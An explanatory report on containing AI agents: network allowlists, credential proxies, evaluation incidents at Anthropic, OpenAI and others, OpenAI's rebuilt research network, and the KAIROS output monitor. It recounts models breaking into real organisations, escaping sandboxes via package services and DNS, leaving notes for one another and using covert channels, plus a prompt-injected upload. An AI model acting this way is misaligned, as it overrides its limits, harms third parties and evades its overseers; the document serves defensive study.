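Vercel puts its control in a similar place, but it works even if the program ignores proxy settings. Tuttle describes a firewall on the host machine that captures every outbound connection and name lookup, applies the same policy to both, and reads the requested name from the unencrypted opening of the connection. Vercel chose this design because a web proxy breaks databases such as Postgres. Claude Code has that problem because most database drivers ignore its proxy settings and can't connect even to an approved host.

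### Credentials that the agent never holds

If the registry is private, npm also needs an access token. Every other program in the sandbox can read a token stored where npm can read it, and anyone who copies the token can keep using it after the sandbox shuts down. By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read almost any file on the computer, including stored credentials, unless the developer lists the files to protect.

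One way to protect a token is to mask it. The command receives only a placeholder and sends that with its request, and the proxy swaps in the real token on the way to an approved host. A program that sends the placeholder anywhere else leaks only a useless string. The developer can tie each credential to particular hosts, which is worth doing because the proxy will otherwise supply it to any host on the allowlist. To make the swap, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, a feature Anthropic still labelled experimental in October 2026.

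Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a version for Claude Code on the web, which runs in the cloud instead of on the developer's computer. The sandbox holds only a limited credential for git, the tool programmers use to track and share code. A proxy checks that credential, confirms that the agent is sending code only to its assigned branch, and attaches the real token before contacting GitHub.

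An agent that can't see a token can still use it. If the token permits deleting a repository, the proxy will attach it to a deletion request unless another rule prevents this. Tuttle describes such rules at Vercel, where an operator can set the firewall to add a credential only to certain kinds of request. Generated code can then submit results to a service but not read other people's results.

### What an approved destination can receive

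An allowlist is most useful against attackers who need to send stolen data to their own server. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the safeguards that look for suspicious requests had nothing suspicious to detect. Blocking unlisted addresses would have stopped the transfer, and preventing Claude from reading the credentials would have stopped it earlier.

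The list does much less when an attacker can use a destination already on it. The same article describes a leak from Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Cowork needs Anthropic's service to work, so api.anthropic.com has to be on the list. Someone outside the company reported that a file containing hidden instructions had led Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because the domain was approved.

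Anthropic now describes each entry on the list as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves everything a program can do there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Anthropic's engineers fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that passes requests to the service only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy had to be inside the virtual machine because an upload from Cowork looked the same to Anthropic's servers as one from any other customer.

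Anthropic could make this repair because it runs both the sandbox and the destination. An operator who approves somebody else's service usually can't control what that service stores, publishes or passes on. Tuttle gives the example of untrusted code turning a trusted package service into a relay to other destinations. A team that approves github.com to let its agent update a private repository has also approved uploads to a stranger's public one, since Claude Code's proxy receives the same domain name in both cases. Anthropic also warns that the proxy relies on the name a program supplies, so malicious code may be able to hide a connection's real destination.

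Narrower rules make it harder for an agent to send data out. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) describes OpenShell, a sandbox in which each approved destination is open only to named programs. An operator can also set OpenShell's proxy to decrypt requests, allow those that fetch data, and block those that upload it. But an agent can still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests. Narrower rules also take more work to write, because the operator has to know which operations each service needs.

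Some of an agent's traffic may bypass the list. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages runs outside it under separate permission rules, as do the connectors that link the agent to other services. A developer who wants a single boundary around all of this has to run Claude Code entirely inside a container or virtual machine.

### Hacking tests with the internet left open

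For some work, the right allowlist is almost empty. Irregular, a security firm, tests how well AI models can hack before developers release them. It uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. Developers switch off some of a model's usual safeguards for these tests to measure its full ability, so it is more important that nothing can leave the test environment.

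Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when that isolation was missing. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment through an unknown software flaw, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In three of Irregular's exercises, Claude had attacked real organisations. The prompts said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected, and neither company had noticed.

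In September Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. The incident happened in January, about six months before anyone discovered the problem.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident in August. Irregular had told an OpenAI model that it had no internet access, but the environment did have access, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real website's domain.

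| Model | Who was affected | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data and deleted records; recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems, including a security company's scanner | Published a malicious software package that they installed, then used stolen credentials to get further into the security company |
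| Anthropic's internal research model | One company | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An OpenAI model | A website whose domain matched the fictional target's name | Exploited a basic weakness, then found and used the site's credentials |

Other developers had the same problem. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson calling the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google was a fourth. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Irregular's chief executive later said the firm had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected this the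 same day.

The companies' accounts of the discovery are not fully consistent. Constantin reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July. Anthropic says it found its first three incidents itself on 24 July and notified Irregular on 27 July, two days before OpenAI heard from Irregular.

Irregular put the frequency at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, typically after hundreds of turns, according to Calcalist. Someone reading a sample of transcripts could miss events this rare, but they still matter because developers run these tests in bulk. At a rate of one in 20,000, for example, a developer that ran 100,000 simulations would expect about five.

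### A sentence in the prompt is not a barrier

Claude was told it had no internet access, but nothing blocked it from connecting. The statement may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to think real systems were part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic thought this mistaken belief largely explained the attacks. By September, it had decided that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that let them continue.

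The researchers tested this by rerunning parts of Mythos 5's transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

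A network block doesn't depend on what the model believes, and Anthropic thinks one would have prevented all four incidents. That seems right, since each attack needed a connection that should not have existed. But the incidents are poor evidence of how well a working block would hold against a model that tried to get past it, because Claude had no need to escape and, according to Anthropic's July account, never deliberately tried to.

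The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related problem in July, in a test where it had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks the models could attack but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. OpenAI says two of them involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular's tests had no comparable alarm, perhaps because nobody expected outside traffic.

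### New rules for test environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Earlier in the year, the company had been setting its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, but it had overlooked tests run by outside firms.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and then resumed them under new rules. A test environment should have no internet access by default. It should connect only to the service that runs the model, and the access keys should be kept outside the environment. Testers should verify this setup before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for holes in the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts should give an instruction, such as "You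 should not access the internet", instead of stating that there is no access.

Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation and monitoring. Semafor reported that Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

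Checking the setup matters because many sandboxes are open by default. Vercel's sandboxes start with unrestricted internet access. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox unless the developer has configured it to refuse. Tuttle mentions systems that treat an empty allowlist as permission to connect to any address. An operator can catch all of these problems by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox and checking that the attempt fails.

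### Approval prompts and the people who answer them

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code asked for permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. With the sandbox on, commands can run unattended within its limits. Anthropic measured an 84% drop in permission prompts, so for many developers the restriction makes the agent more convenient.

The remaining prompts offer limited protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier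 blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

The experiment tested commands rather than domains, but a request to approve an unfamiliar web address is at least as hard to judge. If the allowlist grows each time a tired developer clicks "Yes", it may come to include whatever the agent asked for. The strict setting avoids this by refusing unlisted domains without asking, but it causes more commands to fail.

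Users started a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. In that mode, Anthropic's sandbox also lets commands connect to unlisted domains unless the strict setting or an administrator's lock is on.

### Broken tools and upkeep

Installing a package fails until someone approves its registry, and some registries serve files from more than one domain. Other tools fail even when their destinations are approved. Docker, which many programmers use to run software in containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Git connections that use SSH, a common way of logging in to other computers, fail on Macs.

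The usual remedy is to let the tool run outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access to files and the network. Anthropic advises keeping these exceptions narrow, because Claude may be able to edit a file that an exempt tool then runs. When a command fails, Claude can also ask to retry it outside the sandbox. If the developer has already approved that type of command, the retry goes ahead without a prompt. Organisations can turn these retries off.

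Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. A rigid policy can also prevent a lot of useful work. The strict version of KAIROS halved the number of harmless tasks completed, although it restricts more than network destinations.

Temporary permissions, as in the staged access that Tuttle proposes, can reduce the upkeep. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier replaces most permission prompts, Claude lists the domains that each command needs. If the classifier approves them, access lasts only for that command, so the permanent list doesn't grow. Because the agent itself proposes the domains, the protection depends on how well the classifier judges them.

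Research is harder to fit into an approved list because nobody knows in advance which sites will be useful. Hacking tests have the same difficulty. Irregular maintains that models need internet access for a full test of their abilities, even though it has now cut that access off (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). In its own post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm calls for common standards on when a model under test should be online.

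Isolation can also interfere with a company's other defences. Businesses often install software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack, but it can't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

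## How OpenAI closed its research network in 2026

OpenAI had deliberately cut its test machines off from the internet, whereas Irregular's were online by mistake. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models got onto the internet through an internal service they used to install software. OpenAI spent the following months rebuilding its research network, and in September a model got out of the partly rebuilt version.

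### Containers, a package service and a web cache

OpenAI had restricted outbound traffic for at least two years. In June 2024, its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* described a policy of blocking all destinations by default, with a short list of exceptions. An earlier OpenAI post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, had proposed isolating networks so that AI systems could work offline.

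Before July 2026, each training or test task ran in its own container, a sandbox that separates a program from others on the same machine but usually shares the core of the operating system with them. The container gave the agent a command line, Python, a browser and tools for installing software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, engineers set network access separately from the container, so it could vary by task. Some tasks had no internet access, while others allowed limited browsing or installing packages.

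Containers got their packages from Artifactory, a commercial program running inside OpenAI's network. Researchers wanted this service because a model can't learn to write realistic software without installing libraries. Artifactory could download packages from the internet so the containers didn't have to, and training runs were less likely to fail when a public registry had a problem.

Other tasks needed web pages. For these, engineers could add a web cache, a server that supplied internet content under central rules. The cache was supposed to let OpenAI block forbidden destinations and track what each agent did on the network.

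OpenAI says these controls balanced security and usefulness given how it understood the threat at the time. They worked only if agents used the package service just to get packages.

### From the first warning to disclosure

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models reached the internet through the package service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

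The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. Some of the models' usual safeguards were off, as is common in hacking tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some may have no known solution. Agents that were stuck on these tasks searched for the answers online.

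The technical report gives these dates for what the agents did and how OpenAI responded.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Used the package service to get onto the internet | Around this time, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Responders traced the alert to a hacking test and advised that it could continue |
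| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package service, which they had taken over | Security staff took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Gained control of a research cluster | Investigated an alert about unusual use of credentials and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company |
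| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

The agents were online for 11 days before the alert that led to their discovery. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. By 27 June, the responders knew that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know how significant those messages were. They treated the outage as a security breach in one service, closed the routes they had found, and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had seen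 models escaping in late May and let the work continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

The alert on 19 July was about credentials. No alert about outbound traffic had revealed the agents, probably because their traffic came from a service that was allowed to access the internet.

### Indirect routes

On 9 July, an agent that had taken over its sandbox's virtual machine tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent reached the internet through the package service instead.

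OpenAI calls such routes "transitive". If a sandbox can reach a service and the service can reach the internet, an agent that takes over the service can reach the internet too. To find these routes, an operator has to list everything the sandbox can reach, then everything those systems can reach, and continue until the list stops growing. A sandbox with three approved services that each connect to ten other systems may depend on the security of 33 systems. OpenAI's list of possible routes includes shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.

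Anthropic had run into a similar problem when its office agent uploaded files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. That approved destination was on the public internet, so data was obviously leaving the machine. OpenAI's package service was inside the company's network, so it was easier to overlook as a way for data to leave.

The web cache was also a way out of the network. It was meant for fetching web pages, but in May, agents on an unrelated task used it to send requests that created content on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

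A map of the network can also go out of date while the agents are working. By 19 July, the agents had administrator rights over a research cluster (a group of machines managed together) and had created new connections between it and the public internet. A check of every route in June would not have found these connections.

Shared services also connect the sandboxes to one another. Many tasks used the same credentials for the package service, so one agent could leave a note there and another could read it. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate passed on what they had learned about getting out of their sandboxes, so other agents could build on it.

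### Four layers in the new design

On 20 July OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes and required every task in them to run in a small virtual machine. It also cut off the sandboxes' access to the package service and later removed the service from the research environment. In August, the company described the design that would replace these emergency measures.

In the innermost layer, each high-risk task runs in a virtual machine. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's operating system still has to break through the software that simulates the machine to reach the real one. This is harder than escaping an ordinary container, but a virtual machine isn't enough by itself. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model for security work escaped from a standard virtual machine three times in Dinaburg's tests.

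The next layer has two separate network controls. One is in the sandbox, and the other is in the cluster's infrastructure, where an agent that has taken over only its sandbox can't change it. OpenAI also added technical controls to stop a task or a compromised service from creating new routes for itself, as the agents had done in July.

Two controls are much better than one if their faults are independent. Suppose each has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that an agent could exploit. The chance that both do is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. But if engineers use the same rules in both, the chance is 1% again. Both controls also have to allow traffic to approved services, so a second firewall that allowed traffic to the package service would not have stopped the agents in July.

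The third layer therefore covers the services that high-risk tasks can still reach. OpenAI said it would isolate, restrict or replace each of them so that none offers a less protected way out. For example, a package service stocked in advance doesn't need an internet connection while agents are using it, but a task will fail if it needs a package that isn't in stock.

In the outermost layer, OpenAI looks for attempts to get around the other three. It checks approved connections for signs of intrusion and for unusual volumes of data. The volume check is related to the upload limits that protect model weights, but it raises an alert instead of enforcing a cap.

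In August OpenAI staff could still approve live web fetching case by case for lower-risk research. High-risk tasks could have no direct or indirect internet connection and could use only cached web content. The strictest rules applied to all hacking-related work and to Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

### The DNS incident of 20 September

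The next escape happened during an ordinary search exercise. According to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese news report, a research model was supposed to identify a person from clues in blog posts by searching a stored copy of the web. When its search failed, the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS lookups and used it to contact a public chatbot.

As in July, the model got out through a background service that sandboxed programs need. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model did any damage this time.

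Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown that should then have ended the run failed, and the model continued for about two and a half hours.

OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did gain access, and monitoring detected it, but the alert didn't stop the model.

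OpenAI ended the affected run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September, during the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

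The pause ended on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is much faster than the earlier two and a half hours, but it doesn't include the time before someone or something gives the order. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in August, staff who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the work.

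The table shows how much difference each step makes, assuming a model has found a channel that carries 1 bit per second. An ordinary internet connection is millions of times faster.

| What happens after the model gets out | Time until output stops | 256-bit keys sent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after 15 minutes, then shutdown fails, as on 20 September | 2 hours 45 minutes | 38 |
| Alert after 15 minutes, staff take 30 minutes to decide, new system halts the job | 46 minutes | 10 |
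| Alert after 15 minutes, immediate halt order | 16 minutes | 3 |

A faster switch would hardly help now, because detection and the decision take nearly all of the time. Halting every job as soon as an alert goes off would save the half hour, but each false alarm would interrupt a training run.

### Training on a stored copy of the web

On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened the isolation of its training and test environments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the most advanced models now browse and search a cached copy of the web instead of the live internet throughout their training. OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards are in place.

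The model that escaped in September was already supposed to be using such a copy. The new rule removes the exceptions that allowed live access during frontier training.

Engineers collect the pages for an offline copy beforehand, and a request for a missing page fails. The model can still write a secret into the address it requests, but the address goes no further than OpenAI's own server. An ordinary web cache would fetch the missing page from the live site, and the site's owner would then receive the address, which can contain whatever the model wrote into it.

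A fixed copy also helps research, because every attempt at a search exercise uses the same pages and researchers can compare attempts fairly. They can also leave out pages that contain test answers, which the models were looking for in July.

A stored page can't take a booking, log a user in or show today's news. Engineers can build imitation websites for some of these tasks, but a model that has practised only on imitations may do worse on the real web. Many sandboxes also share the server holding the copy, as they did the package service before it. If agents could change anything on that server, they could leave messages there for one another.

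OpenAI can't yet isolate training completely because, as Constantin reports, tests need some outside connections to run and be monitored. Engineers need metrics, such as how quickly a model is learning and whether any chips have failed. They also need logs of what the agents did, because the monitors would have nothing to inspect without them. Identity services check which programs and people may use each system and can withdraw a stolen credential. An alert about credentials exposed the agents in July.

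An agent could send data out through any of these links. For example, a log records the commands an agent types, so the agent partly controls what the log contains. In principle, a data diode could carry metrics and logs out without letting anything back in, but it wouldn't work for identity checks, which need a reply. Halt orders also have to come in from outside, so if every link were outward-only, the operator couldn't stop a run over the network.

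### What OpenAI's own models found

OpenAI red-teamed the new design by having teams of its strongest models attack it, including a forthcoming version of GPT-6 Astra specialised for security work. The agents tried to reach the internet, cross boundaries inside the research network and pass messages between isolated tasks. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, which, going by Altman's figure, is roughly what OpenAI's models generated for all users in a day or more in early 2024.

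The agents found new paths to the internet, and some escaped from hardened virtual machines by combining several flaws. OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of the open-source software involved, including the Linux kernel, which also helps other companies that use it. According to Constantin, OpenAI said its agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss.

Agents in separate virtual machines also exchanged test messages when the machines shared physical hardware. This is the shared-computer problem that Lampson described in 1973. 机器之心 reports that most of the channels were slow and hard to use.

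Slow channels are no threat to model weights, but they could carry the answer to a hacking test, which may be only 30 characters long. At eight bits per character, a channel that carries 1 bit per second would send that answer in four minutes. If agents shared answers this way, the test results would be meaningless even if no data left the building.

The surest remedy is to give each task its own physical machine, but small tasks would leave much of the hardware idle. OpenAI added monitoring for the hidden channels. Gligor's warning about auditing also applies to this monitoring, which may detect that a channel is in use without revealing what was sent.

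In most of the messaging experiments, researchers either told the agents which way to send the message or gave them a method for encoding and reading it. In another experiment, the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest themselves. The results show what current models can do when given the task and some guidance, but not how often they would try this on their own.

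In May and July, agents began leaving each other notes without being asked to, and in September a model looked for a way out because a search was going badly. They used much easier routes than shared hardware. A model that finds the easy routes closed might give up or move on to more difficult ones. The red-teaming can't show which, because its agents had been told to attack.

Even if testing found no flaws, that result wouldn't stay valid for long, because OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. Its strongest models now test the containment continually, so the attackers in the tests at least improve along with the models being contained.

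### Paused work and delays

Rebuilding the network delayed a lot of research. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that involved executing code or using tools with possible internet access. Fairly soon, it restored a limited way to run code, then decided task by task what else could resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. When OpenAI published it on 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other tasks were waiting for engineers to move them to the new environments. Engineers were moving safety and alignment research first. OpenAI wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier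 research".

Astra's possible hacking ability would have required stronger security even without the escape, so it is hard to say how much of this slowdown the escape caused.

The September pause added 11 days. Together, the two pauses took up 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, although they covered different kinds of work and smaller experiments continued during the first. OpenAI also shut down the research model behind most of the July attack, along with the models derived from it, and locked away their weights. The new monitoring continuously uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored.

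OpenAI could have avoided part of this loss. If the responders had stopped the hacking test on 27 June and investigated the package service properly, they would have given up some test results, but the agents might never have reached Hugging Face.

### Similar steps elsewhere and criticism of OpenAI's response

On 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's own incidents had happened in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's rule also covers training, where losing the live web is likely to matter more because models learn to browse by practising.

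The UK's AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident in July. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most testing around the end of September. By then, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them.

In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) had already spoken to outside security specialists who thought that ordinary network restrictions might no longer be enough for the most capable models, and that tests might need an air gap. An air gap would probably have kept the July agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped them from leaving each other notes inside the test network. OpenAI's October design is a compromise between ordinary restrictions and an air gap,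 because it keeps the links for monitoring and control.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to how OpenAI understood the incident. He found some good practical measures in the August plan but little new detail or deep reflection. He complained that the technical report included almost none of the models' reasoning and that OpenAI's staff "think the problem is mostly prosaic".

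Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's problem is more fundamental than ordinary security, which the company could handle by finding and closing holes as it would against any intruder. A company whose models keep looking for ways around their limits has to find every hole before they do, and each generation of models is better at searching.

The September incident supports parts of both views. A gap in a DNS filter is a common mistake with a known fix, but the model that found it was only trying to identify a blogger.

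OpenAI first saw the July break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its updates page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Its August plan already included changes to training. OpenAI is extending the use of graders that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken or impossible and then asking for clarification or stopping safely.

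## Monitors that check each output before it is released

OpenAI's monitoring detected the September escape within minutes but didn't stop it. A monitor that must approve each output before release avoids that problem, because nothing gets out while people decide what to do. KAIROS, which Hempel and colleagues described in October 2026, works this way.

KAIROS runs an agent in a virtual machine with only three channels to the outside. The file channel leads to the user's working folder, the network channel passes through a proxy that decrypts the traffic, and the control channel carries the user's task in and the agent's reply out. The agent can't avoid the monitor by switching between calling a tool, typing a command and writing its own program, because anything it does to the folder or the network still reaches KAIROS as a file operation or a network request.

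### Waiting for more evidence

Some harmful actions look ordinary at first. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows a setup guide written by an attacker. The guide tells it to install a hook, a small program that runs automatically whenever someone saves a new version of the code. This hook tries to send out the user's private key. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would break a lot of normal work.

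KAIROS can postpone its decision about the hook. It puts the hook in a copy of the folder that only the agent can see, and the agent keeps working. When the agent saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send the key. KAIROS blocks that request, and the attempt is a good reason to discard the hook as well.

KAIROS can hold file changes in the copy. At the proxy, it can also hold requests that change something elsewhere, such as a request to post a message, while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. But an agent that requests a web page usually needs the page to continue, so KAIROS has to decide whether to allow that request before sending it.

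The operator writes a policy that settles most cases. KAIROS refuses any action that a rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that control it, such as a message's recipient or the command to run, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. KAIROS sends all other actions to a judge, which can be a person or, as in the tests, a separate language model. The judge can't overturn a refusal under the policy, and KAIROS also refuses the action if the judge's verdict is missing or unreadable.

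On harmless tasks, the policy released 83% of GPT-4.1's actions without consulting the judge. The judge refused only one of the rest.

### Three guarantees and a gap

KAIROS guarantees that every action passes the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before its release, and that refused actions stay invisible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent is completely hostile, provided it can't bypass or tamper with the monitor. They hold whether a harmful action comes from a planted instruction, a misaligned model or a mistake. A monitor that approved everything would also satisfy all three, so they don't ensure that harmful actions are refused.

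KAIROS logs but automatically approves one kind of traffic, the messages the agent has to exchange with the company that runs its model. An operator who doesn't trust that company can run the model inside the virtual machine instead.

Choosing the right actions to release is harder. KAIROS can't follow a piece of data through the model's calculations, so it looks for matching text. It detects part of a private file copied into an outgoing request, but may not detect the same information after the agent has rewritten it. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that an agent may obey an attacker's instructions but won't deliberately disguise data. The success rates measured for KAIROS may not apply to an untrusted model that does disguise data.

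### What KAIROS stopped and what it cost

AgentDyn is a harder test for a monitor than AgentDojo because the agent has to work out many of its steps along the way. On AgentDyn, KAIROS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 1.7%. The agent still completed 51.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 53.3% without KAIROS.

When an attack was under way, though, the agent completed only 37.1% of its users' tasks on AgentDyn, compared with 55.5% without KAIROS. Postponed decisions caused much of this loss, because later steps often depended on actions that hadn't happened yet. The agent kept 90% of its usual success rate on tasks with one postponed action and 62% on tasks with two or more.

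In a third test, called AutoDojo, an attacker program rewrote its planted instructions over six rounds to get past the defence. It succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the attacker's text as the user's wishes. The attacker program was told only whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker who knew the judge well could probably succeed more often.

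The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to generate text. These figures exclude the time the judge takes to run. Calls to the judge increased token use by 17.7% on harmless tasks and 33.6% under attack.

Hempel and colleagues measured the delay on the real system but the protection on simulated tools. In the simulation, KAIROS received the name and purpose of each tool, whereas the real system receives only files and requests. The real system's judge would have to infer more, so it might make more mistakes.

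### A smaller model as the judge

A developer who distrusts its strongest model may have only weaker models to use as judges. Hempel and colleagues tried several sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With a 27-billion-parameter agent, attacks succeeded in 0.7% of cases whether the judge was the same model or one a third of its size. The smaller judge interfered more with the 16 harmless tasks, and the agent completed 13 of them instead of 15.

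This evidence is encouraging but limited. The tests covered only 16 tasks, and the threat came from planted text, not from an agent trying to deceive the judge. Research on control protocols, which studies models that might try to deceive their monitors, generally suggests that a weaker trusted monitor can make harmful actions by a stronger model rarer but can't rule them out.

### Fixed formats, padded sizes and batched timing

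A monitor has less to judge if the agent can send only a few kinds of message. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) proposes an operating system built on this idea. Before starting, an agent has to declare what it needs to read, which tools it will use and where its results will go. It then submits structured requests, such as one to upload a particular file, to a gateway that carries them out, so it never gets a general network connection.

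The gateway checks every field against a fixed format. It also pads outputs to standard sizes and sends requests in batches at fixed times, so their length and timing reveal less.

If an agent can choose any length from 1 to 65,536 bytes for a message, the length alone can carry 16 bits. A gateway that rounds every message's length up to a multiple of 4,096 bytes leaves only 16 possible lengths, which can carry four bits.

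Batching leaves a similar leak, because an agent can still choose whether to send anything in a given batch. With one batch a minute, it can signal up to one bit a minute this way, enough to leak a 256-bit key in a little over four hours. Meeting the limit of 0.002 bits per second that Gligor proposed for short-lived keys would require batches more than eight minutes apart. But even at one batch a minute, a task that needs 50 requests in sequence would take about 50 minutes.

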